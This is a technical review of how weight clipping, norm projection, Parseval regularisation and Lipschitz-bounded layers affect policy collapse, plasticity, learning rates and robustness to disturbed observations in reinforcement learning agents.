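A small change in a policy network's output can change the policy a lot. PPO agents for robots usually draw each action from a normal distribution whose mean comes from the network and whose standard deviation σ is a separate learned number. The difference between two policies is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which equals d²/(2σ²) if the mean moves by d and σ stays the same. A shift of 0.1 therefore gives a divergence of 0.005 when σ = 1 and 0.5 when σ = 0.1. Limiting the network's weights doesn't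 prevent σ from shrinking.

### Policy collapse in PPO

PPO (proximal policy optimisation) collects a batch of experience with the current policy, updates on it several times and then discards it. As a safeguard, it clips the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities rather than the weights, but long training runs can still end in policy collapse.

Elsayed and colleagues trained PPO for 30 million steps on four simulated robot tasks: Ant, Walker2d, Humanoid and HumanoidStandup. The actor and critic had two hidden layers of 64 tanh units, and they ran each setting 30 times. Average reward kept improving with clipping, but without it the reward rose and then gradually declined.

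Two measurements changed along with the reward. The first was an estimate of the KL divergence between successive policies, averaging

(r − 1) − log r

over actions, where r is the action's new probability divided by its old one. (The paper prints the first term as 1 − r, which would make the result negative whenever r is above 1.) Without clipping, the estimate grew during training, on plots whose scales run to 0.8 for Walker2d and to 30 for Humanoid. With clipping, it stayed small.

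The second was the share of saturated units, meaning tanh units with an absolute output of at least 0.95. At that level, the slope of tanh is below 0.1, so less than a tenth of the gradient gets through. Clipping reduced both this share and the overall size of the weights. In Ant, where κ was 5, it affected both less but still greatly reduced the divergence, so saturation is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

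The average curves don't show how individual runs failed. A slow decline in the average could mean that every run got slightly worse or that a few failed completely at different times. McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah (2026) offer a way to tell these apart in *Calibrated Partial Resets*. They count a collapse when reward drops by at least 8,000 from an earlier peak and stays down for at least 4 million steps. These thresholds suit their version of Ant, in which the ground's friction keeps changing, and other tasks would need different ones. Their study compares ways of resetting neurons and does not test clipping.

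### What the choice of environments leaves unknown

Elsayed and colleagues report MuJoCo results only for tasks in which unclipped PPO collapsed. That is a fair way to test a remedy for collapse, but the results don't show whether clipping lowers clean performance in tasks where PPO was already stable.

The length of training also matters. CleanRL's standard run on these tasks is 1 million steps, a thirtieth of the length used in the experiment, and may end before clipping starts to help.

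Such a gain may not carry over to other tasks. An earlier remedy for collapse, giving Adam's two running averages the same period, had delayed PPO's collapse on a robot task. *Adam on Local Time* (2024) tested it on 57 Atari games and on Craftax, a survival game, and found no significant improvement in PPO on either.

The safest way to test weight clipping is to run the agent with and without it for the full planned length on a task that has been stable so far. If the unclipped agent doesn't decline, the difference in final reward shows how far clipping lowers performance.

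### Shrinking exploration as a rival explanation

The root cause of the collapse may be the shrinking of σ rather than the growth of the weights, as Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*. They prove that, under certain conditions, the actor's gradients grow at least in proportion to 1/σ and the curvature of its loss in proportion to 1/σ². The same learning rate therefore becomes less safe as σ shrinks and the agent explores less.

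They tested this with 100 runs per method on Slippery Ant, in which friction changes every 2 million steps. Standard PPO collapsed as its σ shrank. Adding an L2 penalty, which penalises large weights, prevented the collapse and kept σ higher. They then trained PPO without the penalty but set its σ to the values recorded from the penalised agent. Its reward was about the same as the penalised agent's, so in this task the penalty seems to have worked mostly by keeping σ higher.

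In another test, they kept the shrinking σ but lowered the learning rate in proportion to σ². The smaller steps prevented the collapse but did not restore the agent's ability to adapt, and its reward levelled off slightly above 2,000, about half of what the better methods reached.

Nobody has run the same experiment with weight clipping. Clipping the weights might keep σ higher indirectly, and a careless implementation could also clip log σ itself, which CleanRL stores as a separate parameter. A loop that clips every parameter to ±0.375 would stop σ from falling below e^−0.375, or about 0.69. The agent would explore more, and a user could wrongly attribute the result to smaller weights. Anyone testing clipping on PPO should exclude log σ from the loop and record σ for the agents with and without clipping.

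### Ten times as many updates per step

The replay ratio is the number of updates an agent makes per environment step. Raising it lets the agent learn more from each step, but the agent can overfit its early data and lose plasticity. Elsayed and colleagues trained DQN and Rainbow at a replay ratio of 1, ten times their software's default of 0.1. They used eight Atari games, 10 million frames and five runs per setting, with κ = 1.

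Clipping greatly improved both agents, which had learned poorly without it. Elsayed and colleagues also found that clipping reduced the overlap between the gradients that different stored states produced in DQN, so learning from one state interfered less with what the network had learned about others.

The results do not include the same agents at the default ratio. They show that clipping protects agents from the harm of too many updates, but not whether a clipped agent at a ratio of 1 beats an ordinary agent at 0.1. A user with a limited computing budget needs that comparison because the higher ratio means ten times as many updates. Bjorck and colleagues' large critics also became unstable without a constraint, but no one has compared clipping with spectral normalisation in that setting.

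### A 2026 comparison on physics puzzles

Obando-Ceron and colleagues provide the most useful independent test. They trained PPO and clipped only the critic's weights. The training environment was Kinetix, which generates two-dimensional physics puzzles from shapes, joints and thrusters. A curriculum selected which puzzles to repeat based on the agent's results, so the training data shifted even more than usual. The main runs lasted 2 billion steps, with five seeds.

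On the smallest puzzles, clipping did best among the methods that control the weights. Weight decay and spectral normalisation also beat the unmodified agent, but by less. Spectral normalisation worked better on the actor alone than on the critic or both networks. The comparison somewhat favours clipping, since it included four values of κ and three placements of spectral normalisation, but only one strength of weight decay.

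A κ of 8 did much worse than 2 or 4. A very wide interval rarely clips a weight, so the agent should behave almost as if it had no clipping. The interval can also be too narrow, since a κ of 1 did worse than 2 or 4.

They also tried HL-Gauss, which makes the critic predict probabilities over a set of value ranges instead of a single number. On the largest puzzles, clipping alone raised reward substantially, HL-Gauss alone raised it modestly, and the two together did about as well as clipping alone. The large gain from clipping is consistent with their measurements of the unmodified agent, whose weights grew most on these puzzles.

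Their longer tests used both methods together. On the small puzzles, the unmodified agent's reward fell between 2 and 5 billion steps, while the reward of the agent with both methods kept rising. The combination also helped with three other ways of choosing puzzles. These results are encouraging for long runs, but we can't tell from them how much of the benefit came from clipping.

### Defects inherited from GANs

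Weight clipping had a poor reputation before researchers used it in reinforcement learning. Gulrajani and colleagues found in 2017 that the weights of clipped Wasserstein GAN critics piled up at the two ends of the clipping interval. The critics learned overly simple functions that missed the finer structure of the data, and their gradients exploded or vanished unless the interval was carefully tuned.

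Weight clipping can make gradients vanish or explode in deep networks because backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the weights of each layer in turn. If the clipping limit is 0.01 and every weight in a 512-unit ReLU layer is either −0.01 or 0.01, with random signs, a gradient passing back through the layer shrinks to about 0.16 of its length. After 12 such layers, it shrinks to less than a billionth. If the limit is 0.1 and every weight is again at the limit, each layer multiplies the gradient's length by about 1.6, and 12 layers multiply it by about 280.

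Clipping should cause fewer gradient problems in agents than in GAN critics. Elsayed and colleagues' interval narrows as layers get wider, so a layer with all its weights at the limits multiplies the gradient by about κ/√2 at any width. Three such layers multiply it by about 0.35 for κ = 1 and about 10 for κ = 3. In a network as deep as the GAN critics, gradients could still vanish or explode.

Weights are also less likely to pile up at the clipping limits in a value network than in a Wasserstein critic. Steeper scores always improve the critic's objective, so training pushes its weights to the limits. A value network is trained towards finite targets, and weights that are too large raise its loss. If the clipping interval is too narrow for the network to reach those targets, though, training will push its weights to the limits too.

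A network with clipped weights can still represent overly simple functions. In the extreme case, all the weights of the 256×256 layer equal 0.1875, so each output is the same multiple of the sum of the inputs, and the layer discards everything else. It has one singular value of 48 and 255 that are zero. Weight clipping does not stop the small singular values from shrinking, and neither does the one-sided cap on singular values that Kastner and colleagues criticise.

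It is not known whether these defects occur in agents. Elsayed and colleagues leave clipping's effect on what a network can represent to future work, and neither they nor Obando-Ceron and colleagues report how many weights are at the limits. The Kinetix results are only suggestive. On small and medium puzzles, the agent with clipping and HL-Gauss ended with less varied features than the unmodified agent but earned more reward. On the largest puzzles, it avoided the unmodified agent's late loss of feature variety.

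To check whether weights are piling up, a user can record the share of each layer's weights that equal −κs or κs. No study has established how large a share is harmful. If the share keeps rising while reward stalls, the next run should use a larger κ, starting with the output layer, where a narrow interval most directly limits the size of the predictions.

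## Holding weight norms constant and setting the learning rate

Spectral normalisation and weight clipping limit the size of the weights but let it vary below that limit. Several of the strongest recent agents instead keep the size fixed by rescaling the weights to the same length after every update. Their designers do this because the agents contain normalisation layers. When such a layer follows a weight matrix, the size of the weights no longer affects the network's output, but it still determines how fast the layer learns. Fixing the size lets designers control that speed, but requires them to choose a learning-rate schedule.

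In this section, "norm" means the square root of the sum of the squared weights, unless the text says spectral norm.

### How growing weights slow learning

Take a weight matrix with no bias, followed by layer normalisation, and ignore the small constant added to the variance. If θ is the layer's weights written as one long vector, the loss ℓ satisfies ℓ(cθ) = ℓ(θ) for any positive c, because the normalisation cancels the change of scale. Differentiating both sides with respect to θ gives

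∇ℓ(cθ) = ∇ℓ(θ) / c.

Doubling the weights therefore halves their gradients. A step of a given length also changes the direction of a long weight vector less than that of a short one, and only the direction matters here.

Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning*, combine the two effects in an effective learning rate, the rate that would turn weights of norm 1 by the same amount. For a learning rate η it is

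- η / ‖θ‖² for plain gradient descent, where both effects apply;
- η / ‖θ‖ for updates of a fixed size, where only the second applies.

Adam is close to the second case, because it divides each gradient by a running average of its size. If the norm doubles, the effective learning rate falls to a quarter with plain gradient descent and to a half with Adam. The table shows this for a layer with two weights, a learning rate of 0.1 and a gradient that has length 1 when the norm is 1:

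| | Old weights | Step length | New weights | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm 1, either method | (1, 0) | 0.1 | (1, 0.1) | 5.7° |
| Norm 2, plain gradient descent | (2, 0) | 0.05 | (2, 0.05) | 1.4° |
| Norm 2, fixed-size steps | (2, 0) | 0.1 | (2, 0.1) | 2.9° |

With a large ε, Adam falls between the two cases, since halving the gradients then shortens its steps as well.

The norm also tends to grow by itself. Changing the length of θ does not change the loss, so the gradient is always at right angles to θ. By Pythagoras's theorem, each plain gradient step adds its squared length to the squared norm. With steps of length 0.01, a norm of 1 reaches 2 after 30,000 steps and 4 after 150,000, so it grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. The appendix by Lyle and colleagues describes growth proportional to the number of steps, which is true of the squared norm. Adam rescales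 each coordinate separately, so its steps are only roughly at right angles to the weights.

Weight clipping limits this slowdown but does not remove it. With uniform starting weights and κ = 3, a layer's norm can still grow about 5.2-fold, which would cut Adam's effective learning rate to about a fifth. Spectral normalisation that always divides by the spectral norm does not limit the stored weights, so its layers can slow down in the same way.

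Lyle and colleagues deliberately induced the slowdown by training a small convolutional network to memorise random labels for a set of images, then drawing new random labels and continuing training, 500 times over. The weights grew both in a network without normalisation layers and in one with layer normalisation. The gradients grew in the first and shrank in the second, and both networks got worse at later tasks. Rescaling the second network's weights to their original norm after each task, which leaves its output unchanged, kept it learning as well as a freshly initialised one.

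### Normalize-and-Project

Lyle and colleagues turned this remedy into a general procedure called Normalize-and-Project:

1. Put layer normalisation between each weight matrix and the activation function that follows it. Remove the biases, because the normalisation layer's learned offsets do the same job.
2. Store the norm of each weight matrix at the start of training.
3. After an update, multiply each matrix by its starting norm divided by its current norm. A matrix that has grown from 8 to 8.4 is multiplied by 0.952.
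4. Keep the learned scales and offsets of the normalisation layers from drifting, either by rescaling them together or by pulling them gently towards 1 and 0.
5. Choose a learning rate schedule.

The third step, rescaling, doesn't have to follow every update. In the Atari agent Rainbow, rescaling every 1,000 updates gave nearly the same results as rescaling after each one. The fourth step matters mainly in long runs with changing tasks, and most of the single-task experiments skipped it.

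Normalising before the ReLU, as in the first step, can also revive dead units, which output zero for every input and normally receive no gradient. A dead unit still affects the others through the shared mean and standard deviation, so a small gradient reaches it. This would not happen if the normalisation came after the ReLU. Adam enlarges small gradients, which gives the unit a chance to recover.

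Lyle and colleagues found support for the effective learning rate account by training two networks from the same starting weights on the same images in the same order, rescaling the weights of only one after each step. When they adjusted the learning rate of each rescaled layer to match the effective rate of the same layer in the other network, the two networks trained identically. With a single global rate adjusted by the ratio of the norms, they trained almost identically, and with no adjustment there was a small but visible gap between them.

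On a shorter version of the random-label task, with 200 relabellings, Normalize-and-Project was combined with six existing remedies for plasticity loss, including L2 regularisation and a method that resets dead units. The remedies' results differed widely when used without it. Adding it improved nearly all of them and reduced the differences between them, except for the resetting method. Much of the original difference may therefore have come from how well each remedy happened to control the weights.

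The procedure cost nothing on ordinary image classification, where a network reached 94.64 percent accuracy with it and 94.65 percent without.

### The hidden schedule that had been helping

On Atari, Rainbow normally trains with a constant learning rate, on the reasoning that an agent whose data keep changing should never stop adapting. Lyle and colleagues added layer normalisation to Rainbow and held the weight norms fixed, which makes the effective learning rate constant too. The agent often did worse than one whose weights were free to grow, and in some games it failed to improve at all.

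The growing weights had been lowering the effective learning rate, and the agent had depended on that decrease. Lyle and colleagues conclude that some parts of the value function can be learned only with small steps. They argue that this is why weight decay often harms value-based agents, since it keeps the weights small and the effective learning rate too high. The finding is consistent with Gogianu and colleagues' account of spectral normalisation, in which smaller updates produce most of the gain.

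Lyle and colleagues solved this by explicitly lowering the learning rate. They reduced it linearly from 6.25 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶, a factor of about 60, which roughly matches the average growth of the weight norm across games. (Their appendix gives a starting rate ten times higher, which doesn't fit that factor.) On 57 games with four seeds each, Rainbow with Normalize-and-Project and this schedule did better than standard Rainbow, Rainbow with layer normalisation, and Rainbow with Normalize-and-Project at a constant rate.

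The length of the schedule matters as well. On a third of the games, a fast decay gave quick early progress and then a plateau at a lower score. With a decay over the whole run, progress was slow at first and picked up near the end, too late to make full use of the small steps. Of the four lengths tested, reaching the lowest rate halfway through training worked best.

The hidden schedule becomes harmful when the task changes, because the weights keep their size and the new task starts with a low effective learning rate. Lyle and colleagues trained each agent on ten Atari games in turn, for 20 million frames per game, then repeated the sequence. On the second round, the agent with Normalize-and-Project learned about as fast as a new network, while Rainbow did poorly with or without layer normalisation. They restarted the optimiser and the learning rate schedule for every agent at each change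 of game. An agent that can't detect a change of task could not time these restarts, and it might begin a new task with a learning rate that has already decayed.

### Projection in SimbaV2, XQC and FlashSAC

Three recent versions of SAC rescale their weights after each gradient step. Each also makes other changes to SAC, so the benchmark scores alone are little evidence of the rescaling's effect.

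SimbaV2 comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a different team from the one behind PAVE. Each weight vector, meaning the weights that feed one unit, has length 1, and the update is

W ← normalise(W − η · gradient).

The agent also scales the features inside the network to length 1 instead of using layer normalisation, predicts a distribution over values, and rescales rewards. The constraint does not apply to the learned scaling factors after some layers.

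Its predecessor, Simba, relied on layer normalisation and weight decay. On hard humanoid and dog tasks, the effective learning rate rose during training in most of Simba's critic and fell in its output layers. No single learning rate can correct both. In SimbaV2 the rates stayed steady throughout. (Lee and colleagues measure them as the gradient's norm divided by the weights' norm, so their numbers are not comparable with the formulas above.)

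Averaged over 57 control tasks, SimbaV2 scored 0.892 and Simba 0.780, both with two updates per environment step. With eight updates, SimbaV2 rose to 0.911, and it did not need the periodic weight resets that helped Simba at high update ratios. The team also changed one component at a time, with three seeds:

| Version of SimbaV2 | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.892 |
| Constant learning rate | 0.863 |
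| No reward scaling | 0.852 |
| Squared error instead of a predicted distribution | 0.846 |
| Inputs not scaled to length 1 | 0.809 |

In a separate test, the team kept the predicted distribution and the reward scaling but removed the normalisation of both weights and features, and the agent no longer improved with more updates. The normalisation as a whole therefore matters, but the study never removed the weight projection alone, so it does not show how much that part contributes.

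Lee and colleagues call learning rate decay critical. The drop from 0.892 to 0.863 is smaller than the uncertainty of about 0.06 on the second score, so the evidence is weaker than for Rainbow. SimbaV2 also needs less decay, from 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻⁵, perhaps because it trains for only a million steps. (Their table of settings prints the final rate as 3 × 10⁻⁴, which would be an increase.)

*XQC* (Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues, 2025) has the cleanest test of projection. Its agent combines batch normalisation, projection of each layer's weights to norm 1, and a critic that predicts a distribution with a cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classification. On 55 control tasks, the agent matched SimbaV2 on average with about 4.5 times fewer parameters. Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues then removed or replaced each of the three components separately on all 55 tasks, with five seeds. Replacing batch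 normalisation with layer normalisation reduced performance the most, followed by replacing the cross-entropy loss. Removing the projection reduced it the least, but still substantially.

Their measurements also show that fixing the weight norm does not by itself keep the learning speed constant. Without projection, growing weights drove the effective learning rate towards zero. With projection and a squared-error loss, the gradients grew about tenfold during training, and the effective rate, as they measure it, grew too. Cross-entropy prevents this because its gradient with respect to the network's outputs never exceeds √2. With squared error, a prediction that is off by 100 has a gradient of 100. Adam cancels much of a slow increase in gradient size, so cross-entropy's limit probably matters most when errors jump suddenly.

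*FlashSAC* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the newest of the three, scales each weight vector to length 1 and fixes the norm of the learned scales and offsets in its batch normalisation layers. It trains a network of 2.5 million parameters on data from 1,024 simulated environments at once, with only two updates per 1,024 steps. It generally did better than PPO and strong agents that learn from replayed data across more than 60 tasks in ten simulators, with the widest margin on humanoid robots and dexterous hands. A real humanoid robot walked stably on flat ground after about 20 minutes of simulated training with FlashSAC, compared with about three hours with PPO.

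Little of this seems to come from the projection. Kim and colleagues built up the network one component at a time on four robot tasks and added the projection last. It brought modest gains, and they kept it because it made the agent more robust when data were scarce. Its contribution may have looked smaller because the earlier components had already steadied the training. Still, two teams that looked at the projection separately found it helpful but not decisive.

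### Parseval regularisation

Fixing a matrix's norm leaves the ratios between its singular values free. Scaling diag(3, 1) to a norm of √2 gives about diag(1.34, 0.45), in which the first direction is still three times as strong as the second. Parseval regularisation acts on these ratios, like the orthonormal regularisation that Miyato and colleagues tried on GANs. Chung, Cherif and colleagues (2024), in *Parseval Regularization for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the loss for each weight matrix except the last:

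λ · ‖WWᵀ − sI‖²,

where I is the identity matrix, λ sets the strength, and the squared norm is the sum of the squared entries. The penalty is zero when the rows of W are at right angles to one another and each has length √s, in which case every singular value equals √s. For diag(3, 1) with s = 1, WWᵀ − I is diag(8, 0) and the penalty is 64λ.

Chung and colleagues tested Parseval regularisation on a PPO agent with two hidden layers of 64 units. The main benchmark had 20 sequences of ten robot-arm tasks, with a new task every million steps and three seeds per sequence. Parseval regularisation clearly beat the unmodified agent and agents that used layer normalisation, pulled weights towards their starting values, or shrank the weights and added noise. It also did best on a navigation task, a lunar lander and a four-legged robot. In the navigation task, where the goal kept moving, the other agents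 often got stuck with no successes.

Two ablations tested the lengths of the rows and the angles between them separately. Controlling only the lengths gave a small gain, controlling only the angles gave a larger one, and the full penalty did better than either. For these agents, keeping the units different from one another mattered more than keeping the weights from growing. The networks had no normalisation layers, so the argument about effective learning rates doesn't apply to them directly.

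Chung and colleagues also tracked the stable rank, which measures how many directions a layer effectively uses. It is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value (the paper omits the square in the denominator), so it is 2 for diag(1, 1) and 1.1 for diag(3, 1). In the unmodified agent it fell quickly, often below 10 out of a possible 64, while Parseval regularisation kept it close to that maximum.

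But a low rank or large weights may not be harmful in themselves. When Chung and colleagues started agents on single tasks with weights several times larger than usual, learning hardly changed. Reducing the rank of the starting weights sometimes helped, and an intermediate rank was best. These were fresh networks trained on one task, so the results do not rule out damage that builds up over many tasks. They do suggest that neither measure is enough on its own to diagnose a damaged network.

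Strictly orthogonal layers also restrict what the network can represent. Chung and colleagues loosened this restriction by adding a learned scale and offset for each unit, or a single learned scale for the inputs. Either addition improved the agent with Parseval regularisation but made the unmodified agent worse.

### The methods side by side

The main comparisons in these five studies do not include spectral normalisation or weight clipping, so the evidence in the table comes from different agents and tasks and can't be used to rank the methods.

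| | What it controls | Lipschitz bound on the whole network | Cost | Settings to tune | Evidence in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | Largest singular value of chosen layers | Yes, if it covers every layer, the norms are accurate and the activations have known constants; agents rarely meet these conditions | Two matrix-vector products per layer in each forward pass | Layers, limit | Large gains for DQN with Adam and for deep critics; mixed for small critics, with one collapse |
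| Weight clipping | Size of each weight | Yes, if it covers every layer, but far too loose to use | One comparison per weight per update | κ | Prevented PPO's collapse on four robot tasks; good results on physics puzzles |
| Normalize-and-Project | Norm of each weight matrix | No useful bound | One rescaling per matrix, as rarely as every 1,000 updates, plus the normalisation layers | Learning rate schedule, treatment of scales and offsets | Best of four Rainbow agents on 57 games; kept learning across ten games |
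| Projection in SimbaV2, XQC and FlashSAC | Norm of each weight vector or layer | No useful bound | One rescaling per update, plus the normalisation layers | Learning rate schedule | Strong results on more than 50 tasks each; a smaller part of the gain where tested separately |
| Parseval regularisation | All singular values, through a penalty | Not as used, because the last layer and the learned scales are free | 2 to 11 percent more running time | λ, s, added scales | Best of the methods tested on four sets of changing tasks |

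The strength λ depends on the network's width. Chung and colleagues divide it by four when the width doubles.

### Fixed norms do not make a network insensitive to its input

In a network with fixed weight norms and normalisation layers, a small change in the input can still cause a large change in the features. Consider a layer with two units whose weight vectors are both (1, 0), so each has length 1. For the input (0.01, 1), both units output 0.01, and scaling this pair to length 1 gives (0.71, 0.71). For the input (−0.01, 1), the result is (−0.71, −0.71). The features have moved by 2, a hundred times the input change of 0.02, even though the weight vectors and the normalised feature vector all still have length 1.

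A proof by Lyle and colleagues leads to the same conclusion for value networks. In a ReLU network without biases, adding a normalisation that divides each layer's features by their length divides all the predicted action values for a given state by the same positive number. Rescaling the weights does the same. The action with the highest value therefore stays the same in every state, and any disturbance that changes the original agent's choice also changes the normalised agent's choice. Training with the constraint would lead to different weights, but the constraint does not steer them towards a less sensitive policy.

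Limiting the output range does not prevent abrupt changes in the output either. The critic in SimbaV2 can predict only values between −5 and 5, but its prediction could still jump from −5 to 5 between two nearly identical states.

Chung and colleagues measured sensitivity directly by computing the slopes of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs. With Parseval regularisation, the slopes varied less in size and fewer were extreme, but they were larger on average than in the unmodified agent.

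After training, batch normalisation is easier to analyse than layer normalisation because it divides each feature by a stored standard deviation that no longer depends on the input. Each batch normalisation layer therefore contributes a fixed factor to the network's Lipschitz bound. The bound is finite, but features with a small stored standard deviation can make it very large, and neither XQC nor FlashSAC includes anything to prevent this.

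## Constraining a policy against disturbed observations and what it costs

Protecting a policy against disturbed observations requires bounding the whole network that chooses the action, which is the actor or, in an agent like DQN, the value network. Tightening this bound can make the task impossible to learn, and the point at which that happens depends on the type of layer. Spectral normalisation did badly in the most direct comparison of layer types, but it worked well on a walking robot.

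### How the bound limits an attack

If an attacker can change the observation by at most d, and the policy network has a Lipschitz bound of L, a continuous action moves by at most Ld.

A network that chooses among separate actions gives each one a score, and the agent takes the action with the highest score. If no score can move by more than Ld, the gap between two scores can shrink by at most 2Ld. The agent's choice therefore cannot change when the margin, the gap between the two highest scores, exceeds 2Ld. A smaller L does not by itself make such an agent more robust, because halving every score halves both L and the margin and leaves the agent's choice just as easy to change.

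Most of the bounds so far measure d as a straight-line length (the ℓ2 norm), but attacks on images usually limit the change in each pixel (the ℓ∞ norm). A standard Atari input has four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, so a change of c in every pixel has a length of √28,224 · c, or 168c. An ℓ2 bound therefore gives much weaker protection against per-pixel attacks than its value suggests. The difference is smaller for a robot with 49 sensor readings, where a change of c in every reading has a length of only 7c.

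### Setting L and measuring how much the network uses

For continuous actions, the bound follows from the disturbance and the tolerance:

1. Choose the largest disturbance d, in the units that the network receives.
2. Choose the largest change in the action that the task can tolerate, and divide it by d to get L. A tolerance of 0.1 and a disturbance of 0.02 give L = 5.
3. Build the network from layers that each have a bound of 1, and multiply both its input and its output by √L.
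4. Train it at this L, at a few values on either side, and without a constraint, using several seeds for each.
5. Search the trained network for its steepest response.

Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, carry out the last step with gradient ascent. Starting from an observation x, the search adjusts a small disturbance v to maximise

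‖f(x + v) − f(x)‖ / ‖v‖.

The largest ratio the search finds is a lower bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, and L is the certified upper bound. If the search finds 1.14 and L is 5, the constant is at least 23 percent of L.

A low percentage can mean that the search missed the steepest point, that the layers can't reach the bound, or that the task doesn't need it. The clean reward helps to tell these apart. If it is good, lowering L may not reduce it. If it is poor, the problem is more likely to be the layers or the training.

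An unconstrained agent's slope is a poor guide to the L that a task requires. On Pong, Barbara and colleagues found a slope of 738 in the unconstrained network, but a constrained network with a slope of 6.9 scored almost as well.

### A pendulum that stays upright

The simpler of the two tasks is to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there. The best policy switches abruptly between full torque in opposite directions, so a small measurement error can reverse the torque.

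Barbara and colleagues trained unconstrained PPO policies and policies built from Sandwich layers, a type of Lipschitz layer described below. The constrained policy with L = 4 reached a final reward of −157, compared with −153 for the unconstrained policy. They then tested both with observations delayed by 0.1 seconds or perturbed by an attack of length 0.11. The constrained policy held the pendulum upright in both tests, with small oscillations under attack, while the unconstrained policy failed in both.

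This was a demanding attack because the attacker could use gradients from the differentiable simulator to lower the reward directly. Across ten networks per setting and 1,024 starting positions, resistance declined smoothly as L rose. At L = 3, the constraint was tight enough to harm performance. The pendulum experiments did not include spectral normalisation.

### Four layer types on Pong

Barbara and colleagues compared an unconstrained convolutional network with four kinds of constrained network on Pong. They trained them all with PPO, using four random initialisations, and tested each over 20 games. Scores range from −21 to 21, and the unconstrained network averaged 20.1.

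| Layer type | L = 5 | L = 10 | L = 20 | L = 60 | L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | −20.2 | −19.4 | −18.7 | 1.2 | 14.8 |
| Almost-orthogonal | −18.9 | −16.9 | −9.3 | 1.3 | 8.9 |
| Cayley | 13.6 | 17.8 | 20.0 | 20.6 | 20.4 |
| Sandwich | 17.5 | 19.5 | 20.2 | 20.6 | 20.2 |

With spectral normalisation, the agent lost almost every point at the three tightest bounds. It won clearly only at L = 100, after learning far more slowly than the unconstrained network.

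They also measured the smallest disturbance that turned the average score negative. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks used projected gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the image to increase the change in the network's output, then brings the disturbance back within its size limit.

| Policy | Clean score | Random noise | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 20.1 | 18.7 | 19.5 | 0.38 |
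| Spectral normalisation, L = 60 | 1.2 | 15.0 | 9.8 | 0.21 |
| Spectral normalisation, L = 100 | 14.8 | 21.5 | 21.3 | 0.49 |
| Cayley, L = 10 | 17.8 | 28.7 | 154 | 1.59 |
| Sandwich, L = 10 | 19.5 | 35.0 | over 200 | 2.08 |
| Sandwich, L = 20 | 20.2 | 30.8 | 99 | 1.53 |
| Sandwich, L = 100 | 20.2 | 20.1 | 43 | 0.63 |

(These sizes are probably on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, because a disturbance of length 200 would be impossible for pixels between 0 and 1.)

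At L = 60, the spectrally normalised policy was easier to defeat than the unconstrained one in all three tests. This is partly because it averaged only 1.2 without an attack, so it counted as defeated after losing a little over one point, while the unconstrained policy averaged 20.1 and had to lose more than twenty. But the almost-orthogonal policy at the same bound had nearly the same clean score and withstood an ℓ2 attack of 19.2, about twice as large as the spectrally normalised policy withstood. At L = 100, the spectrally normalised policy was slightly harder to defeat than the unconstrained one, but its clean score was more than five points lower.

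Sandwich layers gave a much better trade-off. At L = 10 the policy lost 0.6 points of clean score, and an attacker needed an ℓ2 disturbance more than ten times as large to defeat it. Loosening the bound from 10 to 20 raised the clean score by 0.7 points but halved the disturbance needed. Loosening it from 20 to 100 more than halved the disturbance again and hardly changed the clean score, so choosing L = 100 would sacrifice robustness for almost no gain. Tightening the bound from 10 to 5 worsened both clean score and robustness, though Barbara and colleagues suspect that the L = 5 policies had not finished training.

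Two tasks and four initialisations on Pong are limited evidence for general conclusions. The settings also favoured the unconstrained networks, because Barbara and colleagues tuned the pendulum settings for the unconstrained policy and used CleanRL's defaults for Pong, without retuning either for the constrained networks. A longer run or a different learning rate might have helped the network with spectral normalisation, which was still learning slowly when training ended. The Pong attacks were designed to change the network's output, not to lower the score, so an attack designed to lower the score might need smaller disturbances.

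### Why the layer type matters

Because spectral normalisation leaves most of a layer's singular values below 1, the signal usually shrinks from layer to layer and the network never gets near its bound. The table gives the steepest slope that Barbara and colleagues found as a share of L:

| Layer type | L = 5 | L = 10 | L = 20 | L = 60 | L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | 23% | 28% | 30% | 41% | 42% |
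| Almost-orthogonal | 28% | 30% | 38% | 26% | 17% |
| Cayley | 91% | 90% | 83% | 58% | 47% |
| Sandwich | 83% | 69% | 62% | 47% | 43% |

The unused allowance can't be the whole explanation, however. With spectral normalisation at L = 20, the steepest slope was 6.05 and the policy scored −18.7. With Sandwich layers at L = 10, the steepest slope was 6.90 and the policy scored 19.5. Since two networks with such similar slopes had scores at opposite extremes, the kinds of function the layers can represent, or how easily they train, must matter too.

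Almost-orthogonal layers rescale each column of a weight matrix A separately. Column i is divided by the square root of

Σⱼ |AᵀA|ᵢⱼ,

the sum of the absolute dot products of that column with every column, itself included. For diag(3, 1) the sums are 9 and 1, so the result is diag(1, 1), where spectral normalisation gives diag(1, 1/3). The advantage fades when the columns overlap. If they are (1, 0) and (1, 1), the smaller singular value comes out at 0.41, against 0.38 with spectral normalisation. Slow training is a known problem with these layers, and on Pong they did little better than spectral normalisation.

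Cayley layers make every singular value exactly 1. Training adjusts an unrestricted square matrix P, and the code computes

A = P − Pᵀ, W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

If P's only non-zero entry is 0.5 in the top right corner, W is a rotation by about 53 degrees. Whatever P is, W preserves the length of every signal, so only the activations can shrink it. The drawback is that the layer can't shrink a direction that carries no useful information.

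Sandwich layers put a constraint on two matrices and the activation between them:

g(x) = √2 AᵀΨ · activation(√2 Ψ⁻¹Bx + b), with AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I.

Ψ is a diagonal matrix whose positive entries are learned freely. With one input and one output, Ψ cancels and the steepest slope is 2AB, which can't exceed A² + B² = 1. Either side of the activation can therefore stretch a signal greatly, as long as the other side shrinks it to match.

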